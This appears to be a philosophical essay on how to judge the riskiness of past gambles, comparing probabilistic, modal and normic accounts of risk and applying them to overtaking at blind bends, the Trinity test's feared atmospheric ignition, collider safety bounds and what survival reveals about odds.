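Pritchard's best-known argument, from 2015, concerns an evil scientist who has hidden a bomb in a populated area, where nobody can find it in time. In one version, the bomb will explode only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw, the odds of which are about 1 in 14 million. In the other, it will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the football club Accrington Stanley beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds of all three happening are also 1 in 14 million.

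Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is clearly much riskier. If he is right, risk can't be the same as probability. Both rival accounts support his verdict. On one, the lottery bomb is riskier because a few balls could easily fall differently, while the horse, the football score and the Polish sentence are all far-fetched. On the other, it is riskier because no result of a fair draw needs a special explanation, while those three events would be very puzzling.

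Ebert and colleagues put the two cases to 105 people in an online survey. Of these, 55 would rather face the second bomb, 17 would rather face the lottery bomb, and 33 had no preference. But a majority judged the two bombs equally risky, and only about one in three judged the lottery bomb riskier. So people can prefer to face one bomb without thinking it is less risky.

People may also think the second bomb is safer because they doubt the odds of 1 in 14 million that Pritchard stipulates. A bookmaker offered Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 on a cup result similar to the one in the example. If the three conditions were independent and each had those odds, the probability of the second explosion would be about 1 in 125 billion.

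A third bomb creates a problem for both the modal and normic accounts. It explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, at odds of roughly 1 in a billion. It seems much safer than the first lottery bomb, but on both accounts the two are equally risky, because the balls could fall that way just as easily and the result would need no more explanation. The normic account has the same problem with roads. An oncoming car needs no special explanation on a public road, whether the road carries one car a minute or one a week, so on that account overtaking blind would be equally risky in either case.

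*Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (Smith 2026) gives an example that supports the rivals better than the bombs do. Only one revolver in a huge pile is loaded, and it holds a single bullet. Someone picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at an innocent person's head and pulls the trigger. Nothing happens. This was an appalling thing to do, even if the pile was so large that the victim was no more likely to die than on an ordinary drive. Smith's explanation is that the bullet could just as easily have been in that chamber as in any other, so the modal and normic risks were high. A simpler explanation is that people usually have a good reason to drive, while the person with the revolver had no good reason to pull the trigger.

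### Do small risks add up?

Suppose there is a low risk that your car will break down on the way to work and a low risk that you will get stuck in traffic. If nothing else could delay you, it seems natural to conclude that your risk of being late is low. Ebert and colleagues call this *checklist reasoning*. Criminal courts seem to rely on it too, because they require proof beyond reasonable doubt of each element of an offence but do not separately require it for all the elements combined.

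Checklist reasoning is invalid on the probabilistic account, since several small probabilities can add up to a large one, but it is valid on the other two. The closest world in which you are late is either the closest one with a breakdown or the closest one with a traffic jam, so the risk of being late equals the greater of those two risks. The same reasoning applies to the most normal world in which you are late.

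Ebert and colleagues think this favours the normic account, but Hirvelä, in *Metaphysics of risk and luck*, thinks it is a reason to reject both accounts. He imagines a throw of a fair 20-sided die. One person loses €5 if it lands on 2, and another loses €5 if it lands on anything above 1. The second person is obviously at greater risk, but the risks are equal on the modal and normic accounts.

Hirvelä's objection matters for past gambles because people often repeat them. Someone who plans to overtake at the blind bend on twenty evenings has about a 64% probability of crashing at least once, if the evenings are independent. On the other two accounts, the risk for all twenty evenings is no higher than for the riskiest single evening. So neither account can explain why overtaking there habitually is more dangerous than doing it once.

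### Were all actual disasters maximally risky?

A stranger consequence of the modal account is that if a gamble ended in disaster, that disaster was at the highest possible risk of happening. Ebert and colleagues point out that no world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself, so if a disaster happens, the closest world in which it happens is our own.

Two drivers overtake at the bend on the same afternoon, having read the same traffic counts. One gets through and the other dies. On the modal account, the driver who died ran a maximal risk and the survivor ran a smaller one, although neither could have known of any difference. The account also implies that even the careful motorist killed by a falling tree was at maximal risk. It therefore comes very close to the sceptic's view that failed gambles were certain to fail, though it conflicts with the sceptic's view that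 successful ones carried no risk.

Hirvelä gives an even odder example. Yen buys 999,999 of the million tickets in a fair lottery, and Triss buys the last one and wins. Because Yen lost, the modal account implies that Yen was at greater risk of losing than Triss. It also implies that buying more tickets did not reduce Yen's risk.

Specifying the time at which we assess a risk doesn't help the view that risk depends on how close disaster came. David Lewis could say that a driver who died at four o'clock had only a one in twenty chance of crashing when pulling out. But Hirvelä points out that the actual case is closest to itself at any time, so if it was already true at four that the driver was about to crash, the closest crash was the actual one. Philosophers who think that claims about an open future are not yet true or false can avoid this conclusion, but only for events still in the future.

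Pritchard replies by distinguishing the actual risk from a reasonable assessment of it on limited information. In Ebert and colleagues' main example, a householder is about to drill into a wall in a 1970s house in Western Australia, where walls may contain asbestos. If this wall does contain it, the actual risk of asbestos is maximal, but the householder might still reasonably judge it to be low. Safety inspectors also have to estimate how close a disaster is without knowing all the facts.

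In *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023), Martin Smith argues that this doesn't help the householder. Suppose a friend says, "Go ahead, as long as no wall in the neighbourhood contains asbestos." The householder can't know that every wall is free of asbestos without knowing that this one is, and a householder who knows that has no reason to care about the others. On the modal account, "go ahead, as long as the risk is low" is equally useless, because the risk can be low only if this wall contains no asbestos.

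Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, defends the strange consequence. A person who gets shot was not safe from being shot, and being at risk seems to be the opposite of being safe. Or suppose John has unknowingly spent more than a month living above nuclear waste that kills anyone who stays that long. He is at high risk of dying, whatever his evidence. It would be odd to add that the risk of nuclear waste being under his garden is low.

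These examples support a sense of "risk" that doesn't depend on evidence. They give less support to the claim that all actual disasters were *equally* risky, which Grossi admits is harder to establish. The careful motorist was not safe from the tree but still took very little risk by driving past it.

Smith's objection is strongest when someone still has a decision to make. Someone who looks back on a successful gamble already knows that disaster didn't happen, and can sensibly ask how close it came. Ebert and colleagues similarly note that when people call an event lucky, they normally take for granted that it happened, so the special status of the actual world is less of a problem for a modal account of luck. The modal account may therefore explain how lucky the driver was to get home better than it explains how much risk the driver took.

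### Does risk vary with perspective?

Smith also asks whether an event has a single risk that is the same from every perspective. Suppose two people have bet that a fair coin will land heads. One has not seen the result and thinks there is a high risk that it landed tails. The other saw it land heads and thinks there is no such risk. If there is only one risk that the coin landed tails, at most one of them is right. It would be strange to side with the person who knows less. But if the best-informed person is always right, the risk of anything that happened was maximal and the risk of anything else was minimal, which is what the sceptic says about the bend.

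Smith concludes that risk is relative to evidence, so both people are right, just as the ex ante and ex post figures for the open road were both right.

But risk may depend on more than evidence. If the coin turns out to have two heads, then in a sense there was never any risk of tails, even though neither person knew this. Smith calls this reading "semi-objective". It takes into account certain important facts that people may not know, but never the outcome. The landslip on the closed road is another such fact.

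Smith's argument helps explain why a judgment based on "everything true at the time" should include the landslip but exclude whether the driver got through. If it included the outcome, nobody could judge a risk to be low without first judging that the disaster wouldn't happen. But people need to judge risks precisely when they can't tell whether disaster will happen, and disasters sometimes happen even when the risk was low. This is a good reason to exclude the outcome, but it doesn't tell us whether to include other facts, such as the positions of all the cars.

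### Combining the accounts

In *A unified theory of risk*, Hirvelä and Paterson (2024) make risk depend both on how many possible worlds contain the disaster and on how close those worlds are to the actual one. They give each world a similarity score and divide it by the total of all the scores. The risk of a disaster is the sum of these fractions for the worlds in which it happens.

One of their illustrations has only five worlds. The actual world scores 1, two others score 0.7 each, and the last two score 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 3. With these scores, if the driver got through the bend in the actual world and crashes in just one of the worlds that score 0.7, the risk of a crash was 0.7/3, or about 0.23. If the driver crashed only in the actual world, the risk was 1/3, or about 0.33.

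On this theory, risks add up, and actual disasters need not have been maximally risky. But the outcome still affects the risk. Both versions of the example have a crash in one world out of five, and the risk is higher when that world is the actual one. For the same reason, Grossi notes, a bet on a fair die is slightly riskier if it loses on the number that actually comes up. Hirvelä and Paterson similarly accept that the second bomb was the riskier one if the horse, Accrington Stanley and the Queen all did what that bomb requires.

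It is also unclear how far their theory departs from the probabilistic account. Hirvelä and Paterson say it differs by giving greater weight to closer worlds, but Smith (2026) argues that the two are similar enough to face the same objections. Yang (2021), in *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk*, raises a related problem for modal accounts of luck, which also depend on how many nearby worlds contain an event. Yang asks how anyone could judge this without first judging how probable the event is. At the bend, for example, the obvious method is to look at the traffic counts, which are evidence of probability.

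Hirvelä and Paterson also object that, on the normic account, a fair coin has a maximal risk of landing heads and a maximal risk of landing tails, since neither result would need explaining. Smith responds by extending the scale. An event is at middle risk if no special explanation would be needed whether it happened or not, and at higher risk if its *not* happening would need one. A crash at the bend is then at middle risk, but Smith thinks even a middle risk of death should count as very high.

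O'Sullivan and Mace think people need all three accounts for different purposes. In their view, the concept of risk exists to help people avoid harm when they don't know what will happen. Suppose someone with no heart symptoms is deciding whether to run a marathon. About 1 in 100,000 runners dies of cardiac arrest, but it is hard to work out the figure for this runner. They think it is easier and more useful to ask whether the runner's death would need a special explanation. A city council planning a marathon for 10,000 people should use probabilities instead. Each death would need a special explanation, but there is about a 10% probability that somebody will die. The modal account is useful when nobody has any relevant evidence, for example if an undetected asteroid is heading for Earth.

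Their argument for the normic account is weaker in the bend example, because a driver who has read the traffic counts already has a usable figure. But the idea that different people need different accounts works well for past gambles. A road authority deciding whether to ban overtaking needs to know how often it leads to a crash, while an investigator who wants to know how the driver survived needs to know where the other cars were.

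On the modal account, whether the closed road was risky depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold the blockage fixed, the driver could have arrived slightly earlier or later and still have been safe. But if slightly less rain would have prevented the landslip, a world with an open road and an oncoming car may also be close. Hirvelä suggests that context determines which conditions to hold fixed. The survivors' road raises another problem for the modal account, which implies that the roughly 950 drivers who reached the café ran a smaller risk than the roughly 50 who died doing the same thing.

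| Account | Open road, driver got through | Closed road | Survivors' road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilistic | 1 in 20 on the driver's evidence | 1 in 20 on the driver's evidence; 0 for anyone who knew of the landslip | 1 in 20 for every driver, on what they knew |
| Modal | High, if a crash could easily have happened | Low if we hold the landslip fixed; perhaps high if we don't | High for those who lived, maximal for those who died |
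| Normic | High, because an oncoming car would need no explanation | High on the driver's evidence; low for anyone who knew of the landslip | High for every driver |
| Closeness and number of worlds combined | Depends on how many nearby worlds contain a crash | 0 if we count only worlds with the landslip | Slightly higher for those who died |

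## Was the Trinity test risky if igniting the atmosphere was impossible?

Before the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, some of the physicists who built the bomb had wondered whether its heat would start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world and kill everyone. We now know that the laws of nature made this impossible at any time, whereas a landslip made a crash on the closed road impossible for only one afternoon. Whether the physicists were entitled to be sure of this beforehand depends partly on what they had calculated by then.

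The Trinity bomb, tested in the New Mexico desert, used conventional explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it detonated. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, by the Los Alamos laboratory's historian Carr (2021), most scientists there did not trust this design enough to use it in combat untested. In case of radioactive fallout, 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles were ready to evacuate people nearby, but evacuation could not have helped if the atmosphere had ignited.

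### What the physicists had worked out by July 1945

In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan published a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled a meeting of about eight physicists at Berkeley in 1942. Edward Teller hoped to use the heat of an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and he asked whether the same heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this. Later, at Los Alamos, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail.

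It is unclear how much of Konopinski's work existed on paper before the test. Some sources refer to an unpublished report that he and Teller wrote in 1943. The analysis that people usually cite, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, so nobody could have read it before the test. Some accounts wrongly date it to six months before Trinity, which would make it part of the case for going ahead. It probably resembles the wartime reasoning, since Konopinski and Teller had worked on the problem during the war.

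A recollection by the mathematician Richard Hamming, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, suggests that someone was still checking the numbers shortly before the test. A man asked Hamming to check some arithmetic that he said gave the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic apparently correct, but said he could not vouch for the formulas for the *cross sections* of oxygen and nitrogen, which measure how likely nuclei are to react when they meet, because nobody could have done experiments at the energies involved. The man replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics. The Center for AI Safety takes this to show that at least one author of LA-602 had doubts. That goes too far, because Hamming doesn't name the man, and people also check arithmetic when they are confident in it.

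Just before the test, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe said that Fermi didn't believe it would and was only trying to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, heard people joking about it minutes before the explosion. When the flash was brighter and longer than he expected, he briefly thought it had happened. So he probably hadn't considered ignition completely impossible, though he had not done the calculations himself.

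### The physics of LA-602

A nuclear reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared these gains and losses at different temperatures. Where they were unsure, they deliberately overestimated the danger.

To estimate the energy gained, they considered collisions between nitrogen nuclei, which repel each other electrically and so rarely fuse unless they are moving extremely fast. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy from one of the most energetic possible outcomes. No one had measured the cross section for nitrogen on nitrogen, which was nearly the same gap Hamming had noticed. They therefore assumed that fast nuclei react whenever they touch, which gives a cross section of about 2 barns (a barn is a tiny unit of area). Later measurements suggest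 that the true value never exceeds about 1 barn.

Air this hot loses energy mainly by radiation. It is a mixture of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, which radiate energy as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of keeping the air hot.

The "safety factor" is the ratio of losses to gains. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter, reaching its lowest value, about 1.6, at just over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

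The authors admitted that a margin of only a factor of 1.6 was disquieting. But a bomb would first have to heat a large enough region of air to 10 MeV. The helium nuclei that carry energy away from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so a hot region with a smaller radius would lose energy too quickly. Heating a sphere of that radius would take all the energy from more than a million kilograms of fissile material, and the authors estimated that at most 1% of a bomb's energy could go into heating the air this way. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so it fell short by a factor of more than ten million. If fusion produced carbon and oxygen instead, a sphere 7 metres in radius might be enough, but the bomb would still fall short by a factor of tens of thousands, and each fusion would release less energy.

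A much bigger bomb could heat a ball of air so large that the escaping radiation would collide with fast electrons and carry off still more of their energy. According to the paper's abstract, this would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

The report is less firm at the end. It leaves open a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could keep itself going, and it calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

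In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reexamined the problem and found that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans can sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. Even if seawater had twenty times as much deuterium as it does, igniting it would take an explosion of about 20 million megatons. So it is reasonable to treat ignition at Trinity as physically impossible.

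### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known figure for the risk comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, after interviewing Compton. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes her account, which says that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in one million, but it was slightly lower. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and seems to be a mistake.

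Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and no results from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

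But Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck. If so, the figure is a poor estimate of the odds but a rough guide to how much risk Compton thought was acceptable. AI Impacts multiplies it by the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion and gets an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Tolerating that much risk is hard to reconcile with another remark of Compton's. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports him saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind.

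### "Not a matter of probabilities"

Bethe rejected Compton's figure in print in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The Center for AI Safety replied in 2023 that Bethe had confused objective with subjective probability. Even if his calculations implied that ignition was impossible, he should have allowed for the chance that they were wrong. Mathematicians, for example, accepted a proof of the four-colour theorem for years before someone found a flaw in it.

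Bethe's statement is correct if it is about objective chance. But he also told Horgan that he had been completely certain at the time of the test. That certainty was a credence, and whether it was justified depends on the evidence he had.

Teller seems to have thought that the evidence in July 1945 left some room for doubt. Three months after the test, he wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the scientists' conclusions had then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. Still, he was describing a risk that had shrunk since July. The laws of nature had not changed, so the objective chance of ignition can't have shrunk, and he must have meant something like evidential probability.

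### What a proof of impossibility leaves over

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility of a mistake. Let X be the claim that the catastrophe happens, and let A be the claim that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. If the report concludes that catastrophe is impossible, P(X | A) is 0 and the first term disappears:

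P(X) = P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Even given an argument that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, the probability of catastrophe is above zero unless the argument is certainly sound or a mistake in it could not possibly matter. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall probability is then one in a million. Ord and colleagues apply the same two numbers to a report that puts the risk at one in a billion, and get just over one in a million. So once we allow for mistakes, the overall risk is almost the same whether the report's own figure is one in a billion or zero.

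A mistake in calculating a risk is often as likely to make the estimate too high as too low, but an estimate of zero can't be too high.

Ord and colleagues base their figure for flawed arguments partly on retractions. One statistical estimate is that if every journal in a large biomedical database were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers would be retracted. This is only a rough guide, because many flawed papers are never retracted and nuclear physics may be less prone to error than medicine. To do better, Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Hamming had checked only the calculations, and his doubts were about what went into the model.

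The other number, P(X | not A), is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we usually have very little idea of it. There are reasons to think it was very small for LA-602. Most mistakes would have been harmless. If the true cross section had been twice the assumed one, the safety factor could have fallen below 1 at the very highest temperatures, but the bomb would still have been tens of thousands of times too weak to heat enough air. Ignition would have been possible only if the physicists were wrong about both the energy balance and the heating, or had missed some quite different way for air to burn. But the two parts of the argument rely on much of the same nuclear physics, so they are not fully independent.

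The table uses illustrative values to show how much depends on this second number. The last column counts only the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

| Probability that the argument is flawed | Probability of ignition if it is flawed | Overall probability of ignition | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2,300 |
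| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | about 2 |

Compton's three in a million lies between the first two rows, but that doesn't support his figure, since nobody seems to have derived it this way. The third and fourth rows look more plausible to anyone who thinks an ordinary mistake would not have changed the conclusion. The evidential probability of ignition was small, but nobody has a good method for choosing between one in a thousand and one in a million.

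### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States conducted Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands. The designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Ord and colleagues call this a model failure. The physicists understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

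The Center for AI Safety sees no reason why LA-602 couldn't contain a mistake like the one made for Castle Bravo. In both cases, nuclear physicists at Los Alamos were doing calculations that they knew lives depended on. The Castle Bravo physicists overlooked a reaction, which could also have happened in 1945. Castle Bravo's yield was two to four times the prediction, and an error of that size would exceed a safety factor of 1.6.

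But Castle Bravo is weak evidence of how often such calculations fail. People cite it because it went wrong, and we would need to know how many similar predictions turned out to be right. Castle Bravo's designers were also trying to predict the actual yield, whereas LA-602 was meant to find an upper limit on the danger and used pessimistic assumptions for that purpose. LA-602 considered other reactions, including those with protons in steam from the oceans, and argued that these could not add much. An error by a factor of four would also have been far too small to matter, because the bomb was tens of thousands of times too weak.

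Castle Bravo therefore makes it hard to defend Bethe's complete certainty, or to believe that the chance of a flaw in LA-602 was as low as one in a million. It gives much less support to the newsletter's conclusion that Trinity "could have" ended in catastrophe, unless "could have" means only that no one had proved it impossible.

### Risk figures for particle colliders

The same problem came up again in 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was about to open at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. One fear was that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Two groups of physicists argued on theoretical grounds that this was extremely unlikely. They also cited astronomical evidence from similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. If these produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon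 would probably not have lasted 4.5 billion years, and we would see more stars exploding.

One group concluded from the evidence about stars that the probability of a catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied this bound by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that the bound was not enough to show that the experiment was safe, because no government would approve RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The other group's weakest bound, about 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. This group had written in an earlier draft that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

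Kent emphasises that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The Moon's survival may not rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000, but that doesn't mean there was such a risk. He accepts that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. Compton's figure, in contrast, was supposed to be an estimate.

Kent also asks how small a risk of global catastrophe should be before people accept it. British policy on nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk of events that would typically kill only a few people below one in a million per year. Scaled to the world's population, that standard would require a risk of global catastrophe well below 1 in 10^15 per year, even if future generations were given no weight. Compton's limit was about three billion times that figure, although he was deciding about a single test during a world war.

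A single calculation probably can't justify a figure as low as Kent's. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument based on stars. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.3%. The analysis also ignored that observers can exist only where their planet has survived, and nobody corrected this until RHIC had been running for five years. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned in a talk that the probability of a disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider was below 1 in 10^40. A number that low could be the probability of disaster if the physics is right, but nobody can be that sure of the physics.

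As a remedy, Ord and colleagues suggest using several independent arguments, so that a flaw in one is less likely to matter. They praise the Large Hadron Collider's analysis of black holes for this. According to the analysis, any black holes would quickly evaporate; if they were stable instead, they would probably keep an electric charge and so stop harmlessly in stars and planets; and if both these claims were wrong, any black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that we can still see.

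### Does this argument forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that we can still act even if a proof of impossibility is never enough. We can't prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so. Not dropping the pencil therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out.

In a comment published by the Center for AI Safety, a newsletter reader turned this reply into an objection about Trinity, pointing out that *not* detonating the bomb might also have ignited the atmosphere. To call the test riskier than not testing, we need a reason that doesn't depend on the calculation in doubt.

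A mistake in the physicists' calculations seems much more likely to have made the test dangerous than to have made cancelling it dangerous. The atmosphere had not ignited for as long as there had been life on land, and cancelling the test would leave it as it was. Detonating the bomb would heat air in a way nobody had before. Physicists also knew that nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so Teller's worry was about a specific mechanism.

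But the comparison with the pencil becomes more persuasive as the calculations improve. Once physicists have ruled out every specific way for air to burn, only the suspicion that they have overlooked something remains, and people can have that suspicion about almost anything new. Kent gives a more practical answer to the worry that strict limits would halt science. He thinks we should wait until someone identifies actual experiments that such limits would make impossible, and he points out that further theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have reduced the bounds for RHIC considerably.

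### Trinity in arguments about AI

People who warn about artificial intelligence often cite Trinity. The Center for AI Safety argues that physicists understood nuclear reactions far better than anyone understands AI, so AI developers have even less excuse for dismissing the possibility of a catastrophe. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing down AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One of them, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, wrote in a public comment that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and went ahead anyway (copied in akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The worry was about nitrogen, and the physicists who had studied it had rejected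 it well before the test, but Zhao's fear that an arms race will lead people to take excessive risks doesn't depend on this example. AI Impacts cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5–10% probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction, which is more than ten thousand times Compton's limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost everything, and replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, which can't be said of Trinity's.

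### Which sense of "risky" fits

If "risky" refers to objective chance, Trinity did not risk igniting the atmosphere, because the chance was always zero, whether or not the world is deterministic. The test also did not come close to doing so, since ignition would have required different nuclear physics or a vastly more powerful bomb.

If Trinity was risky, it was risky relative to the evidence available in July 1945. On that evidence, the probability of ignition was above zero, because the physicists could have made a mistake and had not measured one of the most important quantities. It is less clear whether the probability was high enough to make the test risky. The one-in-a-hundred threshold used for the bend is far too high when everyone on Earth might die. Every row in the table counts as risky by Kent's standard, but only the first does by Compton's.

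The physicists were also better informed than the driver on the closed road. They were more like a driver who has correctly concluded from good evidence that the road is closed. That driver's risk is much smaller than one in twenty, but it isn't zero, because conclusions drawn from good evidence are sometimes wrong.

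## What does surviving a gamble show about its odds?

The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, which gave the physicists a little evidence that their argument for its safety was sound. Suppose the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it was flawed, the test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere. By Bayes' rule, the safe outcome would lower the probability of a flaw only to 1 in 1,001, because the test would almost certainly have been safe even if the argument was flawed.

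Surviving a gamble is much better evidence about its odds when people were unsure of the odds beforehand and would probably have died under some of the odds they considered possible. If they already knew the odds, they learn nothing new about them by surviving, however bad the odds were. People also tend to conclude all at once from a safe result that the gamble was never very dangerous, that repeating it would be fine, and that whoever predicted safety is a good forecaster, but each conclusion needs a separate argument.

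### The quarry road

A stranger overtakes at another blind bend, with a quarry beyond it. Nobody has counted the traffic there. If the quarry is working, a lorry is in the way half the time. If it has shut, something is in the way one time in a hundred. The stranger thinks the two cases are equally likely, and so estimates the risk of a crash as (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.01), or 25.5%.

The stranger survives. Out of 1,000 strangers in this position, 500 would face a working quarry, and 250 of those would survive. The other 500 would face a shut quarry, and 495 would survive. So 250 of the 745 survivors, or about 34%, overtook near a working quarry. The estimated risk for the next trip falls to (0.34 × 0.5) + (0.66 × 0.01), or about 17%. Further safe trips lower the estimate quickly, as long as the quarry doesn't open or shut between trips.

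| Safe trips in a row | Probability that the quarry is working | Estimated risk per trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 17% |
| 3 | 11% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 3% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.05% |

A local driver who knows that the quarry is working learns nothing about the risk by making a trip safely. Ten safe trips in a row would have a 1 in 1,024 chance, and the risk on the eleventh would still be 50%, just as Lewis's coin keeps its 50% chance of heads after landing heads 86 times in 100. But outside games of chance, people rarely know the odds this well. If the local driver is 99.9% sure that the quarry is working and puts the chance that it has shut at 0.1%, ten safe trips should reduce the driver's confidence that it is working to about 52%.

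After one safe trip, the stranger can give three different figures for the risk. On the evidence available at the bend, it was 25.5%. The best estimate now of what it had been is 17%, an average of two possibilities, because the true figure was either 50% or 1%. The probability that the stranger crashed, given that the stranger is alive and well, is 0. The sceptic is right that people should use new information, but using it to estimate the odds gives 17%, not 0. The 25.5% is still the right figure for judging whether the stranger should have overtaken.

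### Two games with revolvers

*Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) describes two dinner parties at which the guest has to play a game with a gun. At one party, the host brings out a box of identical revolvers. Half are empty, and half have a bullet in every chamber. The guest picks one at random, aims it at their own head and pulls the trigger. A guest who survives may then pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if the revolver is empty. The guest should accept, since the $40 profit is certain because a full revolver would have fired.

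At the other party, every revolver has three bullets and three empty chambers. A surviving guest may pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if a randomly chosen chamber of the same gun is empty. Here the guest should refuse. The chance that the chamber is empty is still one half after the guest survives, so the bet loses $10 on average.

Given what they knew, both guests faced a 50% risk of death. At the party with the mixed box, the uncertainty was about which gun the guest had picked, and surviving removed that uncertainty. At the other party, there was nothing to find out about the gun.

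The mixed box also resembles the closed road, since a gun that turned out to be empty could not have killed anyone. But a guest who puts the empty gun back and draws again faces a 50% risk again, because the first draw revealed only what was in one gun. Someone who thinks determinism makes every chance 0 or 1 should see ordinary overtaking in the same way. On that view, getting through shows that a crash was impossible in today's traffic, but the driver will face different traffic tomorrow.

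People disagree about whether it matters that a dead guest could never consider the bet. Dynomight thinks it doesn't, because the guest could just as well fire the gun into the ground and go home if it went off.

### Sixty-two years without a nuclear war

Dynomight designed the games to help decide whether an estimate of the risk of nuclear war should come down after years without one. Suppose that just after the Cuban missile crisis, someone estimates that it had a 25% chance of escalating to nuclear war, and that there is a 4% chance each year of an equally severe crisis. Together these give a 1% chance of nuclear war per year. Then 62 years pass without a nuclear war. At a constant 1% a year, the probability of that was about 54%, so it is not much of a surprise.

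According to Dynomight, that depends on how sure the person was of the 1%. Someone might have thought the yearly risk could be anything from 0% to 5%, with an average of 1%. With this broad prior, the estimate falls to 0.637%, but with a narrow prior concentrated close to 1%, it falls only to 0.986%. Someone completely certain of 1% would not change the estimate at all, like the guest with the half-full revolver.

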